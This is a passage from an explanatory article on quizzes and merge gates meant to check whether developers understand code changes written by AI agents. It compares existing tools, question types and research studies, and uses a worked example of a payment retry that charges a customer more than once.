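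That score is close to chance. Each question has four options, so guessing gives an average of 2.5 correct answers out of ten. Ten questions are too few to show much more than that, and the test may also have been harsh. Rare edge cases came up as often as everyday behaviour, and Berdy later found that a few of the options marked wrong were also correct. Even so, a developer who ships code every day would hope to do clearly better than chance, and he had seen no sign in his ordinary work that he wouldn't.

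Berdy worried about learning false answers from a model, so he doesn't let it make up the answers. Each question must come from an assertion, the line in an automated test that checks whether the program does what it should. In one question, a team has frozen all merging except for pull requests that match the labels "hotfix" and "urgent". Berdy thought either label would be enough, but a pull request needs both, and the explanation linked to the test that proves it. He then followed the test into the program's code, and says he remembers that code better than the answer.

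The tests make a better answer key than the model's memory, but the quiz can't cover behaviour that nobody has tested. And if an agent wrote both the code and the test from the same mistaken assumption, the quiz would teach the mistake. A commenter on dkamm's Hacker News post, azhenley, had worked on a different solution in 2019. It asked programmers questions about their code and checked the answers with program analysis, which is software that works out what code does.

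Berdy's skill chooses questions in two steps. It first picks a major part of the program, using the weight

(1 − mastery + 0.1) × (1 + d/30)

where d is the number of days since he last had a question on that part, up to a maximum of 30. If mastery is 0.9 and he had a question today, the weight is 0.2. If mastery is 0.3 and he hasn't had a question for a month, it is 1.6, which makes that part eight times as likely to come up. The added 0.1 means that even a part he has mastered completely still appears now and then.

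Within that part, each topic has the weight (1 + wrong answers) / (1 + questions asked). A new topic starts at 1 and drops to 0.2 after four correct answers, but stays at 1 after four wrong ones. Topics he keeps missing are therefore as likely to come up as new ones, and more likely than those he knows. A question he got wrong can return after three days, one he skipped after seven, and one he answered correctly after 14. Berdy chose these intervals by feel and hasn't tested them.

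A daily question suits a developer who is gradually losing track of the whole system, but it would not have caught the double charge in the shop before customers noticed it.

### Who uses these checks?

Litt's quiz has the best evidence of use. He says he and many of his coworkers use the explainer regularly. Several people have also reported their experiences on the page with his prompt, which was last active in September 2026. One of them, Butanium, noticed that the correct answer was always the longest and could pick it without reading the question. Others have published modified versions. skills.sh's *tasks explain diff*, from Notion's plugin for the code editor Cursor, contains a similar explainer with five questions. The evidence for Mergify's daily question is one employee's account of his first ten answers.

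There is little evidence about the blocking tools beyond their code and descriptions. PR Quiz attracted attention on Hacker News, but no commenter mentions having tried it, and dkamm had done only "limited testing". Its repository has a single commit, and its default model is o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

Product Hunt's *Commit Comprehension Gate* page showed no followers or reviews on launch day, and IslandBytes asks for feedback from anyone who tries the tool on a real codebase. PR Guard had one follower there. A listing for Potatoman03's skill showed no stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes) and a last update four months earlier. Understando is also public, but claytonkim's description doesn't mention anyone using it.

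These numbers measure attention rather than use, and a company could run any of the tools without leaving a public trace. Still, no developer of a blocking tool reports how many people passed, how many skipped or whether anyone understood the code better afterwards. Researchers would need such data to evaluate a gate, and they have built a gate, VibeCheck, to study.

| Check | When it starts | What the questions draw on | Who answers, and what it takes to pass | After a failure | What it holds back |
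|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR Quiz | A reviewer approves a pull request of at least 100 lines | Changed code and comments | Reviewer; multiple choice | Three attempts in ten minutes | Merge, if the team requires the check |
| Commit Comprehension Gate | Someone opens or updates a pull request | Diff | Author; three multiple-choice questions, all correct | Unlimited attempts at the same questions | Merge |
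| PR Guard | The author submits a pull request | Diff | Author; three free-text answers that satisfy an LLM judge | Explanation, then another attempt | Merge |
| Understando | The developer commits through Claude Code | Staged diff | Developer; five mixed questions, 80% correct | Correct answers, then new questions or a skip | Commit, if she has installed the hook |
| Code Comprehension Skill | The developer commits, or the agent finishes a piece of code | Code, request and recorded decisions | Developer; usually three questions, 60% correct | Retry, explanation or logged skip | Commit; in strict mode, also the agent's next task |
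| Litt's quiz | The developer asks for an explanation | Change and surrounding code | Author or reviewer; five multiple-choice questions | Immediate feedback | Nothing, apart from his own rule |
| Mergify's daily question | Once a day | Test assertions | Developer; one multiple-choice question | Explanation and link to the test; may return after three days | Nothing |

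## What should the questions ask?

Most existing tools largely leave the choice of questions to a model, although that choice determines what passing the quiz can show. Four kinds of question are worth asking about an AI-written change: how the program's behaviour has changed, what the design gives up, what the change could break elsewhere, and how someone could verify that it works. These questions test different abilities, and each kind needs its own grading method.

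Suppose the agent at the online shop had written a simpler payment retry, without the background queue. The old code sent one request to the payment server, waited up to five seconds for a reply and reported an error if none came. The new code retries up to three times, pausing two seconds before each retry. The agent summarizes the change as "Failed payment calls now retry up to three times", and all the tests pass.

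This works well if the server was briefly down. But the server might instead record the charge immediately and reply too late. The payment code can't distinguish a late reply from a lost request, so it sends the charge again.

| Seconds since the purchase | What the new code does | Charges so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | First attempt, no reply in time | 1 |
| 5–7 | Pause | 1 |
| 7–12 | First retry, no reply in time | 2 |
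| 12–14 | Pause | 2 |
| 14–19 | Second retry, no reply in time | 3 |
| 19–21 | Pause | 3 |
| 21–26 | Third retry, no reply in time | 4 |

One purchase has produced four charges. The longest wait has risen from 5 seconds to 26, the sum of four timeouts and three pauses. That breaks the checkout page, which calls the payment code and stops waiting after 20 seconds. The customer then sees an error message. A second later, the payment code sends the fourth charge, unless the developers have set it to stop when the page stops waiting.

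A quiz could include the question "How many retries are made?" A developer who has read the agent's summary could correctly answer "three" without suspecting any of the problems above.

### Questions about learners' code

Most research on quizzing people about their own code comes from programming courses. *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (Lehtinen, Santos and Sorva, 2021) proposes automatically generating "questions about learners' code" from a student's program for that student to answer. The questions are aimed at students who get a program to work by copying or by trial and error, without understanding it.

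They classify the questions with the Block Model, an existing framework for program comprehension. It distinguishes a program's text from what happens when it runs and what its parts are for, and separates questions about a single element from questions about larger parts or the whole program. For example, "How many retries are made?" is about one element of the text. "How many charges can one purchase produce?" is about the running program, and answering it requires considering the retry loop together with the server's behaviour.

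*Jask* (Santos, Soares and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool of the same name that generates such questions about Java programs from 17 templates. One template is "How many loops does function [f] have?", and the tool fills in the name of a function from the student's code. In a trial, 123 students gave 2,274 answers. They scored above 80% on questions about concepts and terminology but below 50% on questions about what happens when the program runs.

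Caniço and Santos (2026), in *Summative Assessment of Program Comprehension in CS1 with Questions About Learners’ Code*, report similar results by question type. They gave 18 students a 15-question test, which Jask generated from code the students had submitted earlier in the semester. The table shows eight of the 11 question types.

| Question about a given function | Wrong or blank answers |
|---|---|
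| How many times does this call assign a value to the variable? | 11 of 18 |
| How many calls to another function does it make? | 7 of 18 |
| Which values does the variable take, in order? | 13 of 36 |
| How many times does it read from an array? | 5 of 18 |
| How many times does the loop run? | 14 of 54 |
| What are the names of the function's parameters? | 2 of 18 |
| What value does the call return? | 1 of 18 |
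| How many parameters does the function have? | 0 of 18 |

The sample is small, and the volunteers had done better than the rest of the class on the midterm exam. Still, it is striking that only one student missed the question about the returned value, although it is also about the running program. This is probably because students could answer it from the function's purpose. Anyone who remembers that a function counts divisors can tell, without following the loop, that it returns 2 for 7. AI-written code allows the same shortcut. "What happens if the first attempt fails and the second succeeds?" sounds like a question about the running program, but the summary makes the answer obvious. A better question is about a result that readers can't infer from the code's purpose.

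Questions about the text of a program also seem to reveal little about the person answering. Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen (2023), in *Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge*, asked 291 engineering students up to three simple questions about a short program they had just written, and 27% got at least one wrong. Students who couldn't say where the program might jump to its error handling, or what a given line was for, later earned fewer points in the course, but those who couldn't identify the variable names did about as well as everyone else. However, only ten students missed the question about purpose, and course points don't directly measure the ability to work with code.

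Lehtinen and colleagues also report that students in the Jask results felt fairly confident about both kinds of question, despite their low scores on program behaviour. The same template could be easy for one exercise and hard for another, so a fixed pass mark doesn't set the same standard for every change.

*On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 measures of how hard code is to understand with a ranking of eight pieces of code agreed on by five senior engineers. The measures came from several tasks that 44 students did on the same code. Questions about what the code does with a given input matched the ranking best, particularly when the researchers measured how long students took to answer. Questions about syntax, such as how many loops the code has, had almost no relation to the ranking or a negative one. The study compared pieces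 of code rather than people, so it can't show which questions identify a developer who understands the code, but it does suggest that counting loops takes little of the effort that makes code hard to understand.

Research on programming courses addresses only part of what a quiz about an agent's code change should cover. A developer reviewing a change has to compare the old and new versions, whereas usually only one version of a student's program matters. None of Jask's 17 question templates involves comparing old code with new, explaining the reason for a design or providing a test.

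### Changed behaviour

A question about changed behaviour describes one situation and asks what the program did before the change and what it does now. An example is "The payment server records every charge immediately but takes eight seconds to reply. How many charges did one purchase produce before this change, and how many does it produce now?" To answer, the developer has to trace both versions of the code, which is the skill Jask's students found hardest.

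The correct answer is one charge before and four now. If the quiz also asks why, a good answer explains that the new code treats a missing reply as a failed payment. It may add that the old code wasn't entirely safe either, since the customer saw an error message even though the charge had gone through. A program can easily grade the numbers against an answer key.

The model that writes the question could also write the key, but an agent that overlooked late replies when it wrote the retry may then mark "one charge" as correct. It is safer to run the code:

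1. Get the code as it was before the change and as it is now.
2. Replace the payment server with a fake one that counts charges and replies after a delay the tester chooses.
3. Choose a few situations, including normal use and different kinds of failure.
4. Run both versions in each situation, and record the number of charges, the time taken and the result.
5. Write questions about the situations in which the two versions differ.

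For the payment retry, three runs of each version would give these results:

| Fake server | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Replies at once | One charge, success | One charge, success |
| Ignores requests for six seconds, then replies at once | No charge, error after 5 seconds | One charge, success after 7 seconds |
| Records each charge at once, replies eight seconds later | One charge, error after 5 seconds | Four charges, error after 26 seconds |

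The first situation gives no question about changed behaviour, because nothing has changed. The second shows the improvement the developer asked for, and the third shows the fault. A model can still suggest situations and word the questions, as long as the answers come from the runs.

Jask gets its keys in a similar way. It simulates the student's program, records how the variables change and which functions call each other, and takes the correct answer from the record. Caniço and Santos take their inputs from each exercise's test cases, because random inputs may violate a condition the exercise relies on, such as a list being sorted. Jask's simulator handles only basic Java, without the libraries that most commercial programs use, so a team would normally have to run its real code. That takes some setting up if the code depends on outside services. If the project already has a suitable test,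 its expected result can serve as the key, as in Mergify's daily quiz.

An answer key produced by running the code describes only what the code does. The correct answer to the question about charges is "four" even though the shop wants one, so the question has to ask what happens rather than what should happen. The key also depends on how closely the fake server resembles the real one. Some payment services recognize a repeated request and charge only once. If the shop's service does this, a developer who answers "one" may know how the real service behaves, which the key doesn't reflect.

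### Design trade-offs

A question about a trade-off asks why the code takes one approach and what it gives up. For the shop, the question could be "Why does the code retry while the customer waits, and when would a background queue be better?" To answer, the developer has to compare the chosen design with one that isn't in the diff, which requires knowing what the shop needs as well as what the code does.

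A good answer names a workable alternative, the advantages and drawbacks of each design, and a circumstance that would change the decision. Retrying immediately is simple, and the customer usually learns within seconds whether the payment has gone through, but she may have to wait 26 seconds. With a queue, she can leave the page, but the shop has to handle orders whose payment is still undecided and tell her the outcome later. A very good answer would add that neither design prevents duplicate charges. To prevent them, the code could send the same identifier, called an idempotency key, with every attempt, so that a server that supports it can recognize a repeat.

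Running the code can't provide an answer key for this question. It can show that the longest wait is 26 seconds, but not whether 26 seconds is acceptable. That depends on how often the payment server is slow, how long customers will wait and how much extra code the shop can maintain. Two good engineers might know all of this and still disagree. The agent's explanation can't provide the answer either, because the agent may not have known about one of the shop's needs when it chose the design.

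Researchers who study programming courses face the same difficulty. *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* includes the open-ended template "Justify your choice of name [V]", which also asks for a better suggestion. In Lehtinen and colleagues' scheme, a teacher, another student or the student who wrote the answer has to assess it.

A rubric, which is a list of what an answer must contain, makes the assessment more consistent. For the question about the queue, a grader could give one point for each of the following:

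- a workable alternative to the chosen design
- an advantage of the chosen design that is true of this code
- a cost, with its size or the situation in which it arises
- a circumstance in which the developer would choose differently

This rubric doesn't require a particular opinion. A developer who thinks the agent should have used a queue can get full marks. If her answer includes a factual claim, such as the length of the wait, the grader can check it against a run.

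In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) asked ten experienced developers to explain changes they had made to an unfamiliar application with GitHub Copilot. Three language models graded the explanations using one rubric for how the developers had worked and another for the solution. They graded explanations of the solution against the code each developer had committed. That comparison matters because someone who knows how retries usually work can give a convincing account that isn't true of the code in front of them. The researchers revised the rubrics until the grades reached an agreement of at least 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. High agreement shows that the models graded consistently, but all three could still be wrong in the same way.

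Vague answers are common even when the question has a correct answer. In *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code* (Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen, 2021), about a third of students on an online course struggled to describe small programs they had just written. When asked what the outer of two loops was responsible for, some gave answers like "Outer loop executes first", which doesn't explain what the loop is for. In a check on the payment retry, the equivalent would be "It makes payments more reliable." One researcher sorted all the answers, a second sorted 18% of them again, and the two agreed on 86% of those. They would probably have agreed less often on answers about trade-offs, where even a complete answer is a matter of judgment.

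Unlike a written rubric, a colleague can ask follow-up questions based on the developer's answers. If the developer says that retries make payments more reliable, the colleague can ask what happens when the payment server is slow for an hour. This takes up two people's time, so it makes more sense for a payment design than for a new button colour.

### Predicted regressions

The duplicate charges come from the payment code, but the checkout page fails because of a change in another file. A developer who reads only the diff may never think of that failure. A question about regressions makes her look beyond the diff: "Name something in the shop that worked before this change and could fail after it. What would have to happen?"

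To answer, she has to find out which parts of the program use the payment code and what behavior they rely on. A good answer includes the affected part, the situation and the visible failure. "If the payment server stops replying, the checkout page times out after 20 seconds, before the payment code reports its error" includes all three. "It could slow down the checkout" leaves out when the delay would happen and what would fail because of it.

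Someone can grade the answer by running the checkout page with the old and then the new payment code against a fake server that never replies. With the old code, the page receives an error after five seconds. With the new code, it times out at 20 seconds without receiving an error. The shop's existing tests can't be used to find the correct answer because none of them uses a slow enough server.

An open question like this can have several correct answers, including some that the person or model who wrote it never considered. If the developer predicts that refunds will break, the grader shouldn't reject that answer just because it isn't on a list. It is better to run a refund with both versions and compare the results. If that is impractical, a colleague who knows the refund code can judge the prediction.

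A narrower question is easier to grade because it has one answer: "The checkout page gives up after 20 seconds. What will the customer see if the payment server never replies?" But it also tells the developer which part of the program to worry about, so she only has to work out the delay. A team could ask the open question first and then the narrow one, to find out whether she missed the checkout page or couldn't work out the delay. The person or model writing the narrow question needs to have seen more than the diff.

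*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared a coding agent with a chatbot and included a related kind of question. The researchers showed 54 computer science students code from their own websites and asked how a given change to the code would change the site. They found no gap between the agent's users and the chatbot's users on these "change" questions, although the agent's users did worse on the other three types, which covered what was in their code and what it was for. Each student got at most three "change" questions, which is too few to draw much from. The questions also displayed the relevant code, so they didn't test the harder half of the payment retry problem, which is finding the other part of the program that depends on that code.

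### Verification

A verification question asks how the developer would find out whether the code works. She can answer "How would you test this?" with "I'd run the tests." A more specific version is "Describe a test that fails if one purchase can produce more than one charge," which requires her to think of a situation where faulty and correct code would give different results.

A complete answer describes the setup, the action and the expected result. The fake payment server records each charge immediately but waits more than five seconds to reply. The test makes one purchase, lets all the attempts finish and checks that the server recorded exactly one charge.

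Small details determine whether the test catches the fault. If the fake server rejects every request immediately, the code may still retry, but the server never records a charge, so the count stays at zero. If the test counts the charges after five seconds, it finds only one. If it checks only that the customer gets an error message, it passes no matter how many charges there are. A developer who includes the slow reply and the final count understands how the duplicates arise.

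The most direct way to grade a proposed test is to run it. It should fail on the agent's code, which makes four charges, and pass on code that makes one. A corrected version is ideal for the second run, but the old code also works because it makes only one attempt. The second run is necessary because a test with a typo might fail on any code. The grader can also add a mutation, such as reducing the number of retries from three to one. This version still charges twice, so the test should fail, but a test that rules out only four charges would pass. To avoid waiting 26 seconds for each run, the grader can shorten the timeout, the pauses and the server's delay in proportion.

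An agent can turn a developer's description of a test into code, but it may also fill in what she left out. If she writes "test it with a slow server" and the agent chooses the delay and decides to count the charges, the finished test shows the agent's understanding rather than hers. She should state the delay and the expected number of charges herself.

In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen similarly record requests for the agent to check its work separately from tests that the developer runs. They divided their ten developers into four groups by how well their code worked and how well they could explain it. The groups that most often asked the agent to check its work spent the least time testing the code themselves. Ten developers are too few to generalize from, but the finding is a good reason not to accept "I'd ask the agent to test it" as an answer, because it leaves out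 what the agent should look for.

A good answer here is a test that stays useful after the quiz, because the team can add it to the project to catch the same fault if a later change brings it back.

### Faults in multiple-choice questions

Most existing tools use multiple-choice questions, which are easy to produce in large numbers. *Automatically Generating Questions About Scratch Programs* (Obermüller, 2025) used 30 question types to generate about 54 million questions from some 600,000 projects in Scratch, a programming language made of visual blocks. That is roughly 90 questions per project, but a developer who wants to commit her work will answer perhaps three to five, so the difficult part is choosing and wording those few well.

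Little evidence exists about how well models write questions about code. *AutoMCQ* (2025) describes a tool that uses generative AI to write questions about students' programs. Most of the students surveyed said it had helped them understand their code, but according to the paper, only a larger study could confirm this. Students can also like a quiz even if its questions are poor. Most of what is known about faults in the questions comes from people who built quizzes and noticed problems.

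One fault is a distractor, or wrong option, that nobody would choose. If the options for the number of charges are 4, 50, 1,000 and "none of the customers", the developer can answer without knowing the code. Better distractors come from mistakes that people are likely to make. In one question that Caniço and Santos generated, a variable takes values from 1 to 8. Two of the wrong options leave out the first or the last value, and the third lists the values of another variable. The same approach works for the question "What is the longest time the payment code can take before it reports an error?"

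| Option | How someone would arrive at it |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | Adds up the four timeouts but forgets the pauses |
| 21 seconds | Counts three retries with their pauses but forgets the first attempt |
| 26 seconds | Correct |
| 28 seconds | Adds a pause after the last attempt |

These options make guessing harder, and a wrong choice suggests what the developer has misunderstood. Someone who picks 20 seconds might believe the new code barely fits within the checkout page's limit.

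A plausible distractor may turn out to be true, however, as a few did in the quiz Berdy built. He tells his model to base wrong options on neighbouring values in the code, or on what a related part of the program does in a different situation. Apart from those few, the method worked better than he had expected. In their 2023 study, Lehtinen and colleagues examined the students' programs by hand to make sure that nobody could defend a wrong option. Precise questions also reduce the risk. If the question is "What happens when the payment server is slow?", both "The customer waits longer" and "The customer may pay twice" are correct. If it specifies an eight-second delay and asks for the number of charges, only one option can be correct.

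The wording can also give the answer away. A correct option is often longer than the others, as Butanium noticed in Litt's quiz, because a model adds the details that make it strictly true. It may also be the only option that repeats a term from the question. Balepur and colleagues checked for such clues by asking two students to answer 12 questions about code they hadn't seen. The students got 38% right, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the wording evidently didn't help them. Two people are too few to rule out weaker clues, but the method is simple enough for any team to copy.

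Trivial questions are probably the hardest fault to avoid because they are the easiest to write. The name of a new function, the file it is in and the number of retries are visible in the diff, and nobody will dispute the correct answers. Lehtinen and colleagues, in their original proposal, warn that being able to generate a question doesn't make it worth asking. They add that questions draw people's attention to whatever they cover and away from everything else. If all three questions in a quiz are about names and numbers, the developer may conclude that these are what she needed to check.

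A good question can still involve a detail from the diff if the developer has to use it. She needs the number of retries to work out that one purchase can produce four charges, and the length of the pauses to work out the 26 seconds. To screen out questions that only ask her to recall a detail, a team could give each question to a second model with the agent's summary but not the code. If the model repeatedly answers correctly, as it would for "How many retries are made?", a developer who has read only the summary probably can too.

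## Do the answers show that someone can work with the code, or only that they remember what they were told?

An agent often explains its change before it quizzes the developer. If the questions cover the same points as the explanation, she can pass by repeating what she has just read, even if the explanation is wrong.

Suppose the online shop wants to offer free shipping on larger orders, and the agent writes this:

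```
shipping = 4.90
if order.subtotal > 50:
    shipping = 0
```

The agent explains that orders of €50 or more now ship free. But the code uses ">", which means "more than", so a customer who orders exactly €50 of goods still pays €4.90 for shipping. The explanation also leaves out that the subtotal is the price before any discount. Someone who uses a €15 discount code on €60 of goods pays €45 and still gets free shipping.

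The agent then asks how large an order must be to ship free. The answer key is "€50 or more", so a developer who has read only the explanation passes. She would probably fail if the agent instead asked "What does a customer pay for shipping on an order of exactly €50?" and took the answer key from running the code. Passing the original question shows that she remembers the explanation, but not that she can predict what the code does, let alone change it.

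### What a score stands for

Nobody can observe understanding directly, so researchers infer it from things they can observe, such as answers to questions. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects what it is supposed to measure (the construct) and not something else. For example, an optician's chart is a good test of eyesight until the patient memorizes the letters. After that, a perfect score is no longer evidence that she sees well.

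A quiz on AI-written code is meant to measure whether a developer can work with that code. Her score can be too high if she remembers the explanation, guesses from the wording of the questions, or knows the programming language well enough to answer without reading the program. If every question is about what the code does, even a perfect score doesn't show that she could test or repair it.

Researchers seldom check whether people's answers about code predict how well they can work with it. Arvan and colleagues, who updated an earlier survey of code comprehension research, counted 37 studies in which people answered comprehension questions and 30 in which they worked out a program's output. Only four had people extend the code, and four had them fix a bug.

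### Questions that test only memory

In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four engineers at a large software company in the Philippines use Cline, a coding agent, to write a script that finds a certain Excel file and copies its data into a new one. The engineers then answered three recall questions without going back to the code. Two remembered the name of the folder they had worked in, three remembered the name of the first file the agent created, and none knew how many functions the script had.

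Catalan and colleagues wanted to find out how closely the engineers had followed the agent's work. The answers are some evidence of that, but poor evidence of who could maintain the script. The engineer with less than a year of experience got two answers right, and the one with more than ten years got one. But the experienced engineer noticed inconsistencies in the output and gave the agent clearer instructions until the result was correct, so forgetting a folder name evidently didn't stop him from finding a fault. The others' output may have had no such inconsistencies, and four people are too few for a comparison.

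The paper also reports that only half of the engineers understood the script's first function. That figure comes from a survey that asked them how strongly they agreed that they could reliably summarize the function, but didn't ask them to summarize it.

People can answer some questions about their own program without knowing its code. *VibeJam* (2026) describes a small trial in which GPT-5.2 wrote 27 questions about websites that people had built with an agent. The builders averaged 87.5% on questions about which features their website had and 62.5% on questions about which JavaScript functions were in the code. Guessing would have given 50%. People can answer a question about features by remembering what they asked for or what they saw on the finished page. Someone who had never opened the code could therefore pass a quiz made up mostly of such questions.

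### Quizzing students on websites they built with an agent

Balepur and colleagues then ran their larger comparison of a coding agent with a chatbot. The 54 students had up to 50 minutes to build a web page for playing a variant of tic-tac-toe with a five-by-five board and two moves per turn. Half of them, chosen at random, used an agent that edited their code directly, let them accept or reject the edits and summarized what it had done. The others used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt most of the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1. The students didn't know that questions about their code would follow.

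Afterwards, each student got 12 questions tailored to the code they had submitted, three of each kind below. Students could see only the parts of their code shown in a question. The table shows the average scores.

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two pieces of code, which do the same thing, is yours? | 59% | 96% |
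| What is this piece of your code for? | 63% | 86% |
| How would the website change if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% |

Across the four kinds of question, the agent users averaged about 67% and the chatbot users about 84%. The gaps in the first three rows are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.035, p < 0.001 and p = 0.004), but there was no clear gap on questions about the effect of a change (p = 0.916).

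The agent's summaries and the chance to review its edits evidently didn't make up for students not writing the code themselves. Some students may have ignored both. Two wrote that they felt no need to review the changes because they could preview the website.

The four kinds of question don't all measure the same thing, and the widest gap between chatbot users and agent users, 37 percentage points, was on the one that depends most on memory. Students had to pick out their own code from two pieces that do the same thing, so knowing how the game works didn't help. Agent users scored only a little above the 50% they could expect from guessing. Chatbot users had written or adapted their code by hand, and they had less of it to remember, since their JavaScript files averaged 83 lines and the agent users' files 125. The result is good evidence that many agent users hadn't taken in the text of their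 programs, but it doesn't show that they couldn't have explained or changed them.

The questions about purpose displayed the code, so poor memory for its text can't explain the 23-point gap on them. But general knowledge of web development may explain part of the gap. One of these questions asked how a styling rule labelled "body" determines which parts of the page it applies to. Anyone who knows CSS, the language for styling web pages, can answer that without having seen the website. The two groups had similar knowledge of web development at the start, but 43% of the chatbot users' prompts asked for help with syntax. The chatbot users had just practised the languages they needed for the quiz, so they may have scored higher partly because they had learned more about web development.

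Balepur and colleagues suggest two reasons why the agent users kept up on the questions about changes. The questions may have been too easy, or people who work with an agent may still understand how their website behaves, though not the code behind it. The questions may have been easy because they displayed the relevant code, although both groups still got about a quarter of them wrong. In one question, a loop that draws the board stops one row early, and any student who knows JavaScript can tell from the displayed lines that the bottom row will be missing.

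The data don't show whether the agent users understood their websites' behaviour equally well, because individual scores varied so much that the true difference could be 15 points in either direction. Equal understanding would be encouraging, since predicting the effect of a change is part of operational understanding.

The researchers also looked for signs that the quiz as a whole measured understanding. Students who rated their own understanding higher tended to score higher, and the ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in scores. The seven agent users who at least sometimes accepted edits file by file averaged 78%, compared with 62% for the six who sometimes accepted edits just by sending another prompt. These patterns are reassuring but not decisive, because careful reviewers would probably remember more names as well, and those who accepted edits file by file knew more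 about web development to begin with.

Two students who tried some of the questions without seeing the code or the agent's summary did worse than chance, so it is less likely that the scores came from guessing based on the questions' wording. But their results don't show whether someone could pass by remembering an explanation. To test that, someone would have to take the quiz after reading only the explanation.

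### Do higher scores go with better work later?

After the quiz, Balepur and colleagues gave the students 20 minutes to extend their own websites. They had to add a new way to win and a reset button, and give the two players' symbols different colours. Everyone used the restricted chatbot this time, so nobody could hand the work to an agent. Only 16% of the students had expected to have to extend their code.

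The two groups did about equally well on the extension task. The researchers estimate that the former agent users scored 4 percentage points higher, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. Their analysis suggests that two effects cancelled out. The former agent users started with more complete websites, which raised their scores by an estimated 18 points, but their weaker comprehension lowered their scores by about 20.

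Students with higher quiz scores tended to do better on the extension task, once the analysis accounted for how complete their first version was. Without these two scores, the researchers' statistical model explained 5% of the variation in extension scores. With them, it explained 34% according to the paper's text, or 22% according to a figure caption, so most of the variation remained unexplained either way.

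The link between good quiz answers and better work is the experiment's best evidence that the quiz measured something useful. It doesn't show that understanding caused the better work, because a diligent student may both answer well and program well. A team that only wants to measure understanding doesn't need to know the cause, as long as the quiz predicts how well someone will work on the change in question. If the quiz mainly identifies diligent or skilled people, the team learns little about whether a good developer has understood a particular change the agent made.

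The analysis also used the total quiz score, so it can't show whether the memory or the reasoning questions were responsible for the link. Different questions may relate to successful work in opposite ways. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) found a hint of this among 15 students. Those whose performance improved most with GitHub Copilot tended to get better at questions about where to make a change (a correlation of 0.50) but worse at explaining the existing code and predicting the effects of a change (−0.57). Neither correlation remained statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The pattern is still plausible, because Copilot can reveal where a change belongs by making it there. A total score could hide a developer's inability to say what the change does.

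### Questions that track difficult code may not identify people who understand it

Arvan and colleagues' comparison of 14 comprehension measures gives designers some guidance on which questions to choose, but it is easy to misread. Five engineers first ranked eight Java methods separately, each about 20 lines long. They then read one another's anonymous reasons and revised their rankings in two more rounds. They disagreed about how to order 13 of the 28 pairs at the start and four at the end.

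The students answered questions about the same methods with the code in front of them. One method checks whether a project name is valid. For its input-output question, students had to say what the method would return for a given name. For a syntax question, they had to say whether a certain constant appeared in a condition. The table shows how closely some of the measures matched the engineers' ranking. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

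| Measure of how hard students found the code | Agreement with the engineers |
|---|---|
| Time to answer the input-output question | 0.86 |
| The same, counting only correct answers | 0.79 |
| Time to write a summary of what the code does | 0.71 |
| Students' rating of how hard the code was | 0.50 |
| Time spent reading before the questions | 0.50 |
| Time to answer the syntax question | −0.21 |
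| Correct answers to the syntax question | −0.37 |

With only eight methods, chance could explain all but the five strongest of the 14 results. But the contrast between input-output and syntax questions is large, and it remained when the researchers combined the engineers' rankings in other ways.

The study ranked code, not people, so a measure that did well in it may still be useless for comparing developers. For example, the time students took on the input-output question was the best measure of the code's difficulty, but the study's appendix reports no clear relation between that time and any of five measures of their experience and background knowledge. The study therefore doesn't show that a team can judge its developers by timing them.

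Whether students answered correctly was slightly more informative about the students. Those who considered themselves better programmers than their classmates more often answered correctly about the code's output and purpose, but not about its syntax. So did those who reported more experience with object-oriented programming, a common way of organizing code. This is weak evidence for choosing input-output questions in a quiz, because the students rated themselves and only five of the 50 such comparisons the researchers made were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce two or three.

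Arvan and colleagues left out debugging and extending code because those tasks take longer and fewer studies use them. So the results don't show how well any of the 14 measures predicts a developer's performance on the work that follows an agent's change.

### A coherent account can still be wrong about the code

Free-text questions seem harder to pass from memory than multiple choice, but the grader has to decide what the explanation is about. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao and colleagues used separate rubrics for two kinds of explanation. Developers could earn up to three points for explaining how they had worked with the agent, whether or not the code was correct, and up to four for an explanation of the solution that matched the code they had committed.

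The developer at the shop might say, "I asked for free shipping from €50. One test failed because it still expected the old price, so I had the agent update it. Then I tried an order for €80 and saw that shipping was free, so I stopped." This account may be true. It connects what she saw with what she did and explains why she stopped, so it could earn most or all of the points for process. But she could have given it without reading the code, and it leaves out that an order of exactly €50 is still charged for shipping and that the code ignores discounts.

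To earn points for the solution, she would have to explain that the code removes the shipping charge only if the price before any discount is higher than €50. If she repeated the agent's explanation instead, a grader who checked her answer against the code would notice the mistake about €50, but one who compared it with the agent's explanation would mark it correct.

Qiao and colleagues then added both scores over two tasks, for a maximum of 14, and classed developers with at least ten points as having high understanding. A developer could reach ten with full marks for process and only two of four points for each solution. Under the rubric, a two-point answer may contain an important error or leave out the central mechanism. A gate that uses this approach should set a separate pass mark for the explanation of the code.

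The scores still revealed something that the automated tests missed. One developer whose code passed 112 of 136 tests scored zero for understanding and told the researchers, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." Another, whose code passed only 31 tests, not enough to complete the second of the six tasks, scored ten of 14 for understanding. These two cases show only that working code and a good explanation of it don't always go together.

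### How much memory does understanding need?

A quiz should still test some memory. Catalan and colleagues base their questions on Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of thinking skills that educators use. As they describe it, people need accurate recall before they can reason about how the parts of something fit together. A developer who doesn't remember that the shop calculates shipping before it applies discounts has no reason to check that order when she adds a new kind of discount, and she may not notice the mistake until a customer complains.

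The argument is sound, but it justifies some recall questions more than others. A developer doesn't need to remember most names, because she can find a function in her editor within seconds if she knows something like it exists. It is much harder to search for a fact she doesn't know she is missing. So the question "Does the shop calculate shipping before or after discounts?" tests a more useful memory than "What is the shipping variable called?"

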